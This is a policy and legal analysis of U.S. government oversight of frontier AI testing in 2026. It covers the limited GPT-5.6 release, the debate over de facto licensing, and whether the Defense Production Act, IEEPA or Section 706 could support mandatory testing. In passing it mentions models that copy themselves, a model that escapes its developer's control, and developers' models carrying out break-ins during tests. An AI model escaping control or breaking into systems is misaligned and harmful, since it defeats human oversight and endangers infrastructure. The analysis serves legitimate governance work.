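The most developed plan for repairing the system comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published on 9 October. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency with the right expertise can catch an error. The plan has two parts:

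- The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers as outside assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work almost entirely for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision.
- NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A company that runs a power grid could read them and work out whether it qualifies.

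The research centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. The Federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost. A bigger problem is that the centers are not independent of the government. The Federation's list includes a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses that the NSA sponsors, so if that center were chosen, the agency's own contractor would be checking its work. The proposal for published criteria avoids this problem, and NIST could carry it out without a new law. Neither proposal would require developers to submit models, and a later administration could drop both.

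### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government's first big intervention under the new policy came before the framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that the government had asked for the limited start. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* includes both statements and cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released the model widely the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

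Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI said it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list. PYMNTS described them as partners approved by the administration, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described them as entities the government had vetted. If officials could reject a partner, they had considerably more power than OpenAI's statement implies.

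The GPT-5.6 release does not match the order very well. At the time, the agencies still had five weeks to finish the benchmark and the framework. The order offers the government access to a model before the trusted partners receive it, but includes no step at which officials approve the later general release. Yet the government obtained a say over the date of GPT-5.6's public launch, which the order does not mention. The press's account of the 30 days was therefore closer to what happened than the order's text was.

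According to Forlini, Google said on 21 July that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the government now effectively licenses frontier models. It concedes that no single step creates a licence, but says the administration decides what standard a model must meet, who receives it early and when the public can have it. It thinks the export controls on Anthropic's models, two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, showed every other developer what might happen to a company that displeased the government. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, has also called the system de facto licensing. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the process was "almost vibes-based",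 PYMNTS reported.

The administration responds that the framework is voluntary and that section 3(c) rules out a licensing requirement. Free-market groups have partly welcomed this. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute praised the rejection of formal licensing but worried about the government's growing role in identifying frontier models and picking partners. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, supports the same process because a workable mandatory system would first need a benchmark that can show when a model has become dangerous.

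A licensing system normally has a standard, an official who applies it, and a penalty for anyone who goes ahead without approval. Covered frontier models have a standard, which isn't public, and an official who applies it, but the order contains no penalty. Critics have to look for one elsewhere, most obviously in the treatment of Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026) also thought that action might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

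The critics have the stronger case on GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted to launch openly, the government asked it not to, and the company waited until the government was satisfied. It is less clear that the whole industry works this way. The evidence comes mainly from two companies over about a month, and developers might cooperate for reasons other than fear. Heath notes that one OpenAI executive told Politico around the time of the order that the company would push for mandatory evaluations, because no single developer should make such decisions alone. Large developers may also like a system in which they know the officials and their smaller competitors don't. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its own safety concerns, so a delayed launch does not by itself prove that the government demanded the delay.

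Both sides of the licensing debate fear political abuse. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects to the lack of written rules. Its example is an administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group, argues that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whoever wins the next election, and that voluntary testing by CAISI needs no new law. This position is harder to defend after June, because an informal choke point already exists, with fewer limits than a statute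 would probably impose.

### What a company that refused would risk

A developer that declined testing would face no fine, lawsuit or ban under the order. Section 4 directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and skipping a test is not a crime under any of the laws that section lists. But the developer wouldn't learn in advance whether the NSA considered its model dangerous, and it wouldn't help choose which hospitals or banks got early access.

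For a company that refuses testing, the main risk comes from powers outside the order. The Commerce Department could try to use export controls again. Agencies could stop buying the company's products, or the Defense Department could label the company a risk to military supply chains, as it did with Anthropic earlier in the year. Officials who wanted to punish a refusal could cite the model's hacking ability instead, which would often be a genuine concern as well.

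Companies differ in how much they risk by refusing to take part. A developer with large federal contracts, or with many foreign customers and employees whom an export restriction could cut off, has a lot to lose. A start-up with neither has less to lose, although it may need the government's goodwill later. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have almost no reason to take part. A system that relies on relationships with the federal government has the most influence over American companies that were already cooperating, and the least over foreign developers that publish their models for anyone to download.

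### Challenging informal pressure in court

A developer that objected to a request like the one for GPT-5.6 would have trouble getting a court to review it, because the request is not a final agency action. The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. A phone call asking for a delay meets neither condition. The NSA director's decision that a model is covered might meet the first but would probably fail the second, because the developer is legally free to ignore it.

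The First Amendment offers another basis for a challenge. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles that it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could only advise, but its notices mentioned possible prosecution, and police officers visited distributors afterwards to ask what they had done in response. The Supreme Court considered how the scheme worked in practice and held it unconstitutional. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a New York regulator had allegedly pressed insurers to drop the gun group because of its advocacy. A unanimous Court held that officials may try to persuade a company but may not threaten it with government action in order to punish or suppress speech.

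OpenAI could have pointed out that the request came two weeks after the government had in effect taken a competitor's models off the market. The government would reply that it made a polite request about a security problem and threatened nobody. It would also argue that courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech but have not settled whether releasing an AI model is protected, and that a short delay to check for hacking ability is not aimed at anybody's opinions. The developer's case would be far stronger if officials made approval depend on what the model says about politics, a danger that the Center for American Progress also raises.

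Other people affected by a delay would have even more difficulty. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court held that states and social media users lacked standing to sue over alleged federal pressure on platforms to remove posts, because they had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were likely to cause them future harm. A business that lost two weeks of access to GPT-5.6 would face the same objection, because OpenAI could say it had chosen to cooperate.

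The short timescale also makes a court challenge difficult. GPT-5.6 was on general release 13 days after its preview started, which is barely enough time to get a hearing. Courts can hear a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and always ends too quickly for review, but a developer would still have to be willing to sue while its next model awaited review by the same officials. It would have a better case if it refused the request and an agency then used a formal power against it, because a judge could examine the written order and the agency's reasons and compare them with the statute.

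## The Defense Production Act as a basis for AI reporting and testing

Both the Biden and Trump administrations turned to the Defense Production Act (DPA) for things AI developers might not have done voluntarily. In 2023 President Biden relied on it to require developers to report on their models. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use a much stronger part of it against Anthropic. Congress passed the Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the government could put military production ahead of civilian orders.

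Congress let four of the Act's seven original titles lapse in 1953, according to *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023). One of the four had let the government requisition property, through the procedure it called too cumbersome in the steel case. Without that title, a president cannot use the Act to seize a model outright. Congress has since widened the purposes that the remaining titles can serve, partly by broadening the definition of national defence, according to testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2025). The definition now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, which a model with strong hacking skills could endanger.

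### What the Act allows

Title I is the part of the Act that lets the president force a company to do business with the government. Its main section, 50 U.S.C. 4511, lets him require a company to accept a defence order it is capable of filling and to put that order ahead of its others. It also lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that defence buyers routinely use the priority power, including for software. The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when it rationed metals such as aluminium and copper. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the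 government could not otherwise meet its needs without causing real hardship.

Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The general federal law on criminal fines may raise the maximum for a company to $200,000. Either fine is trivial for a large developer, so its executives would worry more about prison. The government can also ask a court to order the company to comply. Section 4557 shields a company from damages for following an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. For example, a hospital whose AI service slowed down because the developer had to serve the Pentagon first could not recover damages from the developer for the delay.

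Section 4555, in Title VII, lets the president demand reports and records, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony, as far as is "necessary or appropriate" to administer or enforce the Act. The Commerce Department uses this power to survey industries about what they can produce and where their supplies come from. Wilful refusal carries the same fine and prison term as disobeying a Title I order. The government must usually keep the information it collects confidential, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains, so the public might never see a test result that a developer had to report.

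Section 4558, also in Title VII, lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. It sets no penalty for a company that stays out. The remaining title, Title III, funds production through loans, purchases and subsidies, and has little bearing on testing.

### Biden's reporting requirement

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and section 4.2 of the order invoked the DPA. It told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", roughly meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. Each company had to report:

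- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected the training from intruders;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company kept them secure;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, and what the company had done in response.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the model reports covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual calculations such as additions and multiplications. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would take about three years to do that many, and no publicly known model had exceeded the threshold when the order came out. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Developers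 can work out before training starts whether a model will exceed a threshold of this kind. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, because a model trained with less of it may still be very good at hacking. In 2026, Executive Order 14409 instead defined covered models through a test of what they can do, which measures danger more directly but can't be run until a model exists.

In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun using the Act to collect the information. The department proposed a permanent rule that September. A company would have had to notify the department each quarter if it had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. The department estimated that the rule would cover no more than 15 companies. It argued that military equipment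 and the companies that supply it were coming to depend on such models, so the government needed to know whether the models were safe and reliable.

The rule never became final. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and no court ruled on whether the Act supported the reports. The revocation withdrew the instruction to the Commerce Department but did not change the statute. As long as the information power remains in force, a president could restart the reports by signing another order.

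### Reporting tests and running them

Rozenshtein describes Biden's order as a duty to report. This is closer to the text than Ball and Frazier's description of it as a testing mandate, which is also how people often remember it. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of any testing they had "conducted" on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and models that copy themselves, so a company that had done no such testing had no results to report.

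The wording that would apply after NIST issued its guidance was less clear. Developers would have to report a model's performance in red-team tests "based on" the guidance, which a cautious developer might have read as an instruction to run the tests. But the order did not explicitly require testing, set a score that a model had to reach or give the government power to stop a release.

A duty to report existing tests also requires the most disclosure from the developers that look hardest for dangerous behaviour. A developer that does little testing can truthfully file a short report. Fixing this would require a duty to run the tests.

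A government lawyer could reasonably argue that the Act already supports a testing requirement. Section 4555 is broad and gives the president considerable discretion. The Commerce Department already requires companies to calculate new figures for its surveys, and running a standard set of questions through a finished model might be no harder than filling in a long survey. The section also allows inspection of a company's "property". If a model counts as property, officials might claim that they can inspect it by running their own tests.

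Ball and Frazier describe the information power as a minor, supporting part of the statute that normally helps officials find weak points in supply chains. The information must also help officials administer or enforce the Act itself. Officials would probably meet that condition if they asked whether the armed forces can rely on a model. Asking whether a stranger could use the model to make a pathogen is further from anything the Act does, although officials could cite its references to homeland security and critical infrastructure.

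Another difficulty is that Congress has written testing powers when it wanted them. In the Toxic Substances Control Act, one section lets the Environmental Protection Agency require a manufacturer to test a chemical, and another lets it demand reports and existing studies. The DPA has a counterpart only to the reporting section. Since *Loper Bright*, a judge would look for the best reading of the statute and would probably take the omission into account.

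The government therefore has a much stronger legal basis for requiring reports of tests already run than for ordering new ones. A modest testing requirement, such as running one published benchmark and reporting the score, might survive a legal challenge. Requiring a full programme of pre-deployment testing would be a much larger claim of authority. Even if that claim succeeded, the government would gain only information, because section 4555 doesn't let officials block a model that fails.

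Title I offers a more inventive route. The NSA could order 30 days of access to an unreleased model as a defence contract and use the time to test it. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company can ordinarily reject such an order for an item it does not supply, which could include a model not yet on sale. The department can override that exception, and the developer would find it harder to invoke once it had given a few banks early access. But a contract for access would not delay the public launch. To do that, the government would have to try the allocation power, and the president might have to find that the model was scarce. Developers can copy a model at almost no cost, so he would probably have to cite a scarcity of the chips that run it.

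### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the DPA unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract prohibited using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those limits, but in January Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, and called this an enormous escalation from Biden's reporting requirements.

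The strength of the threat depended on what the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to supply. If it wanted the existing Claude without the contractual limits, the government could argue that it was ordering the same product, with the same weights and capabilities, on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it sells Claude to nobody without them. Under the regulations, a company can normally reject a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override that. Rozenshtein quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein himself leans slightly towards the government because the allocation power expressly lets the president set conditions.

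The Pentagon might instead have wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the safeguards from the model itself, which looks much more like a new product. Some federal agencies believe the Act can make a company accept orders for things it does not ordinarily make. In 2020 Trump ordered General Motors, a car company, to accept contracts for ventilators, but the company was already preparing to build them and never took the question to court. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, argues that if Congress had meant to give presidents this power, it should have said so clearly. The major questions doctrine supports his argument. But the government can point to the Act's text, which defines services to include developing a critical technology item.

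Rozenshtein compares retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The Pentagon would have been in a stronger position than the FBI because the DPA expressly allows some compulsion, whereas the FBI relied on an old law that only fills gaps in court procedure. But Anthropic could also have made a First Amendment argument, which courts have not settled, that training a model involves editorial choices and that the government cannot force it to express values it rejects.

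Many real demands would fall between these two. A developer may run separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and switching them off changes the service but not the weights. Developers can already let CAISI test versions of their models that have fewer safeguards. A developer that did so might find it harder to tell a judge that no such version existed, although lending a model to testers is very different from selling it to the armed forces.

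The Pentagon later labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and no court decided what Title I allows. Rozenshtein had pointed out that the two threats conflicted, since one depended on Claude being too important to national defence to do without and the other on its being too risky to use. He also thought that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone made Anthropic change its behaviour. If a formal order had come, Anthropic would probably have complied under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and asked a judge within days for an emergency block.

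The dispute should worry anyone who hopes to base safety testing on Title I. A president who can order a developer to hand over an unreleased model for testing can use much the same argument to order a model with its restrictions removed, because the statute requires only that he consider the order necessary or appropriate for national defence.

### An antitrust defence for developers who cooperate

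Section 4558 of the DPA could give developers who agree to test for longer, or to release models more slowly, the antitrust protection that the White House Accord did not. An agreement under that section has to go through several steps:

1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, finds conditions that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs", in the words of the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*.
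2. The government consults the companies and works out an agreement with them. The FTC and the Justice Department must take part in developing and monitoring it.
3. The official who sponsors the agreement certifies that it is necessary, and the attorney general finds that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve its purpose.
4. The agreement takes effect for up to five years, after which the government can renew it.

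A company that follows the agreement can then defend itself against government and private antitrust suits. Amendments to the Act, reproduced by the U.S. House of Representatives, limit this defence. The government must have authorised and actively supervised the agreement, so a private understanding between two chief executives would get no protection, even if their motives were good. The company must also prove that it qualifies, and it loses the defence if its opponent shows that it acted in order to violate antitrust law.

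Most agreements of this kind have dealt with physical supplies. The FTC gives the example of shipping companies that promise vessels to the Defense Department for a military emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) examined the antitrust questions raised by the government's use of the section during the Covid-19 pandemic. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported that Trump invoked the section for munitions makers in June 2026, after the war with Iran had raised concerns about American stockpiles. That effort had been in preparation for nine months, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*, and frontier developers often release several models in that time.

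An agreement among AI developers on safety could plausibly qualify under the Act. If frontier models can break into power grids, the president could reasonably find that they threaten national defence. Developers could then agree to share their test methods, warn each other about attacks and run the same minimum tests on every new model.

An agreement to slow down would be much harder to justify. The title of section 4558 refers to preparedness and the "expansion of production capacity and supply", and a slowdown would work against that expansion. The government could answer that rushed models endanger the infrastructure it is trying to protect. But the attorney general would have to find that nothing less restrictive would work, and a shared testing standard is an obvious alternative. A narrow version might pass, such as a promise that no participant will release a model until the model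 has completed an agreed set of tests. That would slow careless developers more than careful ones.

Such an agreement could remove a legal obstacle for developers that already wanted to cooperate, but it could not make anyone join. A developer that stayed out could release its models on its own schedule and take customers from those that waited.

### Renewal and the argument over the Act's reach

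Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has done so at least 53 times. It missed the deadline in autumn 2025, and the powers lapsed from October into November. Congress then passed a short extension to 30 January 2026, and the annual defence bill moved the expiry date to 30 September, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records.

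The powers did not lapse in September 2026. According to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026), Trump signed a stopgap spending law early that month that extended them along with dozens of unrelated programmes. The text published in August as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) set the new expiry date at 11 December 2026.

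The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four permanent provisions. Section 4514 bars presidents from using the Act to impose wage or price controls without approval from Congress. Section 4557 protects companies that obey orders, section 4558 covers voluntary agreements, and section 4565 is the basis for reviewing foreign investments. If the rest expired on 11 December, developers could still get an antitrust defence for cooperating on safety, but the president would lose the Title I powers and probably the information power in section 4555. The Act is unclear on the information power because section 4555 allows its use for two years after the Act ends, but the expiry clause does not exempt that section.

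Congress can renew the Act retroactively after a lapse. The Act expired in October 1990, and ten months later Congress renewed it, effective from the day it expired. But a retroactive renewal would be of little use against a developer that had refused an order during the gap, because the Constitution prohibits retroactive criminal punishment.

No bill is certain to include the Act's next renewal. Hill (2026), in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed using the annual defence bill to extend the Act to 2031. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), that bill's future was still uncertain in mid-November, after midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January.

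Free-market critics think presidents have stretched the Act far beyond its purpose. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" that administrations of both parties use to subsidise favoured industries. He objects mainly to the spending. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for DPA programmes in its 2027 budget. Ball, a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, and Frazier similarly think mandatory AI vetting would push the Act "past its breaking point".

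The Act's defenders value its speed in an emergency. Schadlow (2025), in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, finds that it has filled gaps in particular emergencies, but concedes that it has had mixed results in strengthening the defence industry over the long run. Congress has generally agreed with the Act's defenders. In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for H.R. 7688, which would extend the Act for five years.

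For AI, the defence of using the Act is strongest for its power to require information. The reports Biden required would have affected about 15 companies, left them free to build and release what they liked, and given the government information it could not easily get otherwise. Republicans still attacked the requirement as overreach, and two years later a Republican administration threatened to use Title I.

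H.R. 7688 would change both powers. It would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000, and create a subcommittee to study how technologies such as AI affect national defence. A president can now use the priorities power in Title I whenever he thinks national defence requires it, but the bill would limit that power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit might not have stopped Hegseth for long, because presidents declare national emergencies by proclamation and dozens are in force at any time.

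## Could a president order testing by declaring a national emergency?

A president can declare a national emergency in a single page, and no statute defines what counts as an emergency. The declaration only lets the president use emergency powers that Congress has granted in other statutes. It would not by itself oblige an AI developer to do anything, so one of those statutes would need to authorize a testing requirement.

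Suppose a president wants to make testing mandatory instead of voluntary, as it is under Executive Order 14409. He declares a national emergency over AI-assisted hacking and orders developers to submit every covered frontier model to the government before release. Officials have 30 days to test each model, and the developer cannot release it until they approve. The June order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing would not stop him, because a new order can replace an old one. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) concluded that any regulation of AI would have to come from Congress. That is about right for models an American company sells to Americans, but too strong for models it sells to foreigners.

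### What a declaration does

The National Emergencies Act of 1976, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code ("War and National Defense"), sets the procedure. The president must send the declaration to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register. Before anyone can use an emergency power, the president must name the statute that contains it, in the declaration or in a later order.

Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency and listed nine sections of law, all about the armed forces and the Coast Guard. The declaration gave him no power over banks, so nine days later he declared a separate emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to freeze terrorists' money.

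An emergency ends if the president proclaims its end or if a joint resolution of Congress ending it becomes law. It also lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days beforehand. Presidents routinely renew emergencies. The first one under IEEPA, declared in 1979 over the Iranian hostage crisis, was still in force when the Supreme Court ruled on tariffs in 2026.

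The 1976 Act originally let the two houses of Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress could not overrule the executive without sending the measure to the president, and two years later Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto.

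Each house is also supposed to consider a vote on every emergency at least once every six months, but a president can keep an emergency in force with the support of a third of either house. An emergency testing order would therefore probably last until the president or a successor dropped it, or a court stopped it. Ending an emergency does not cancel penalties already incurred, so a developer that disobeyed the order could still face a penalty afterwards.

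### The conditions in IEEPA

IEEPA is the obvious statute for the order to cite. Presidents have used it mainly for sanctions, but its wording is very broad. The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* lists what a president may do to a transaction once he has declared an emergency. Among other things, he may "investigate", "regulate", "direct and compel" or "prohibit" it, through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise". He can also demand a report on a transaction before it takes place.

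IEEPA's penalties are much heavier than the DPA's. A company that violates an order can owe up to $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. On a $50 million contract, the maximum would be $100 million. Anyone who wilfully violates an order risks up to 20 years in prison.

Congress limited these powers to emergencies over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. Foreign hackers who use American models to attack American power grids would probably qualify. A lone American who used a model to make a pathogen would not, and neither would a model that escaped its developer's control in California. The break-ins that developers' own models carried out during tests in 2026 would be a weak basis for an emergency, although they alarmed the public more than any foreign misuse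 had. The president also cannot declare an emergency over one threat and use the powers against another.

For the powers relevant here, the transaction must also involve property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A German bank that pays for access to a model has an interest in its contract, but a hospital in Ohio that buys the same access from an American developer creates no obvious foreign interest.

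Congress also excluded some subjects from IEEPA. The president cannot use the act to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The statute's examples include films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds. The president also cannot regulate personal communications under IEEPA if they transfer nothing of value.

A court has already applied these exemptions to block one attempt to control software. In August 2020 Trump used IEEPA to order a ban on dealings with TikTok's Chinese owner. A federal judge in Washington blocked the app's removal from American app stores because the ban would probably have indirectly regulated informational materials and personal communications. The videos that TikTok's users sent one another were clearly informational.

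It is harder to say whether an AI model is informational. A developer can publish a model's weights much like a book, and the statute's list of examples is open-ended. But most customers never receive the weights and instead pay to use a model running on the developer's computers, which is closer to renting a machine. The Treasury's sanctions rules have also long limited the exemption to material that already exists at the time of the deal. Under those rules, the exemption would not cover an answer that a model generates on request, but since *Loper Bright* a judge need not accept the Treasury's reading.

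The exemption does not cover exports that the government already restricts under certain export-control laws. A president who wanted to keep a model from foreigners could therefore put it under export controls first. This exception applies only to exports, so Americans who import information remain fully protected.

### The rule for cloud providers

The federal government has tried once to use IEEPA for AI oversight. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on foreign hackers who rent American computers to hide where they are. It relied on an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015, and it told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers check the identity of foreign customers. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, providers were also to report any foreign customer that used their computers to train a large AI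 model that could help in cyberattacks.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. The rule would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report the training of such models. The department could also have restricted particular foreign customers, or customers in particular countries.

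The proposal fits IEEPA well because the threat came from abroad and each reportable transaction involved a foreign party, even though the duty fell on American companies. It also shows that a rule about foreign customers can impose substantial duties on domestic businesses, since a provider must check its American customers too in order to identify the foreign ones. But the proposal would not have required anyone to test a model or wait for approval, and an American company training a model for itself would have had nothing to report under it.

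The department had not made the rule final when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Trump's own 2021 order remained in place, so a presidential order still called for the identity checks, but none called for the reports on AI training. No court had decided whether IEEPA authorized either requirement.

### What the tariff ruling means for AI

*Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* is now the leading decision on how far IEEPA's broad words extend. Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and imposed tariffs of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10% on most goods from China. He also declared an emergency over trade deficits and imposed tariffs of at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. He changed the rates repeatedly. The Supreme Court affirmed a decision against both sets of tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed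 Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026).

Six Supreme Court justices agreed that the text of IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The relevant sentence uses nine verbs to list the president's powers and does not mention tariffs or duties. Tariffs are taxes, which the Constitution leaves to Congress, and the government could not point to any statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. The government argued that since IEEPA lets a president compel or prohibit imports, it must also allow the milder step of taxing them. The justices rejected this argument because tariffs raise revenue, which makes them different in kind from every power on the list.

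Most of the reasoning in *Learning Resources* does not apply to a testing order, because such an order raises no revenue. Requiring a company to submit its product for testing is an ordinary way to regulate. The justices also declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports, because the case did not require it. The decision therefore does not prove that IEEPA cannot support any AI rules.

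The Court's description of the nine verbs is more of a problem for the hypothetical order. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, described them as actions for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". A California developer selling to an Ohio hospital is neither a foreign actor nor a domestic one engaged in foreign commerce. The decision did not depend on that description, so a lower court could treat it as a passing remark, but it matches the statute's requirement of a foreign interest.

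The three justices who relied on the major questions doctrine also stressed that no president in IEEPA's half-century had used it for tariffs. A developer challenging a testing order could argue that no president had used it to license the domestic sale of American software. The two sides would disagree more about the stakes. The government had estimated that the tariffs would cut the federal deficit by $4 trillion, and 30 days of tests on a few models would cost very little by comparison. The developer would reply that officials had claimed the power to decide whether any leading model could go on sale, and that the Court had applied the doctrine in an earlier case involving billions of dollars in compliance costs.

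The votes in *Learning Resources* give the government some hope. Justice Neil Gorsuch complained in his concurrence that the three justices who avoided the doctrine had, in earlier dissents, read equally broad words generously when agencies wanted to require vaccines, stop evictions or limit power-plant emissions. If he is right, they may be more willing to uphold a safety-testing requirement than they were to uphold a tax. The three dissenters already favoured a broad reading of IEEPA. But all six would still have to find a foreign interest in the transaction, and neither group has suggested that a president can act without one.

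### Section 706 of the Communications Act

The order might also cite section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* under the heading "War powers of President". The section grew out of a 1912 law that let presidents close or seize radio stations in wartime or disaster, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, which calls the section's powers "nebulous".

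Under the section, a president who proclaims a national emergency can suspend the rules for radio stations, close them, or have the government take them over and pay the owners. He can do the same to a "facility or station for wire communication" only if he proclaims that the United States is at war or threatened with war. An emergency over AI-assisted hacking would therefore give him only the radio powers, which are useless for testing a model.

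It is unclear whether "wire communication" includes the internet for this purpose. Jessica Rosenworcel, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), said that no president had directly applied section 706 to the internet, but she also quoted a broad reading of the section from a 2010 Senate report (Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*). Representative Anna Eshoo was worried enough by the possibility to propose limits. Her bill would have required congressional auditors to report after every order under the section, and customers as well as providers to be compensated (Rep. Eshoo's office's *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*). Congress has not added those limits to the section.

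Even if the section covers the internet, it is poorly suited to AI testing. A model is not a station or a wire, though a government lawyer could argue that the data centre running it is a facility for wire communication, since customers reach it over a network. That would let the president close the data centre or take it over, but the section would not let him make the owner submit a product for examination. He could suspend or amend FCC rules, but only in ways that the FCC itself could, and the FCC has no rule on releasing AI models that he could adapt. The maximum fine for a company is normally $5,000. Ball and Frazier's doubts about both statutes are more justified for section 706 than for IEEPA.

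### Which parts of the order would survive

The order requires tests of every covered model before any release. This requirement combines several demands on different companies and customers, and a judge could uphold some of them and block the rest.

An emergency order requiring testing would have its best chance if it covered only foreign customers. The president could forbid American developers to give foreign nationals access to a covered model until the government had tested it. The threat would be foreign, each contract would involve a foreign interest, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) expressly mentions licences. The developer would invoke the Act's exemption for informational materials, and the government would respond that it was regulating a paid service. Export controls on the same model would strengthen the government's response.

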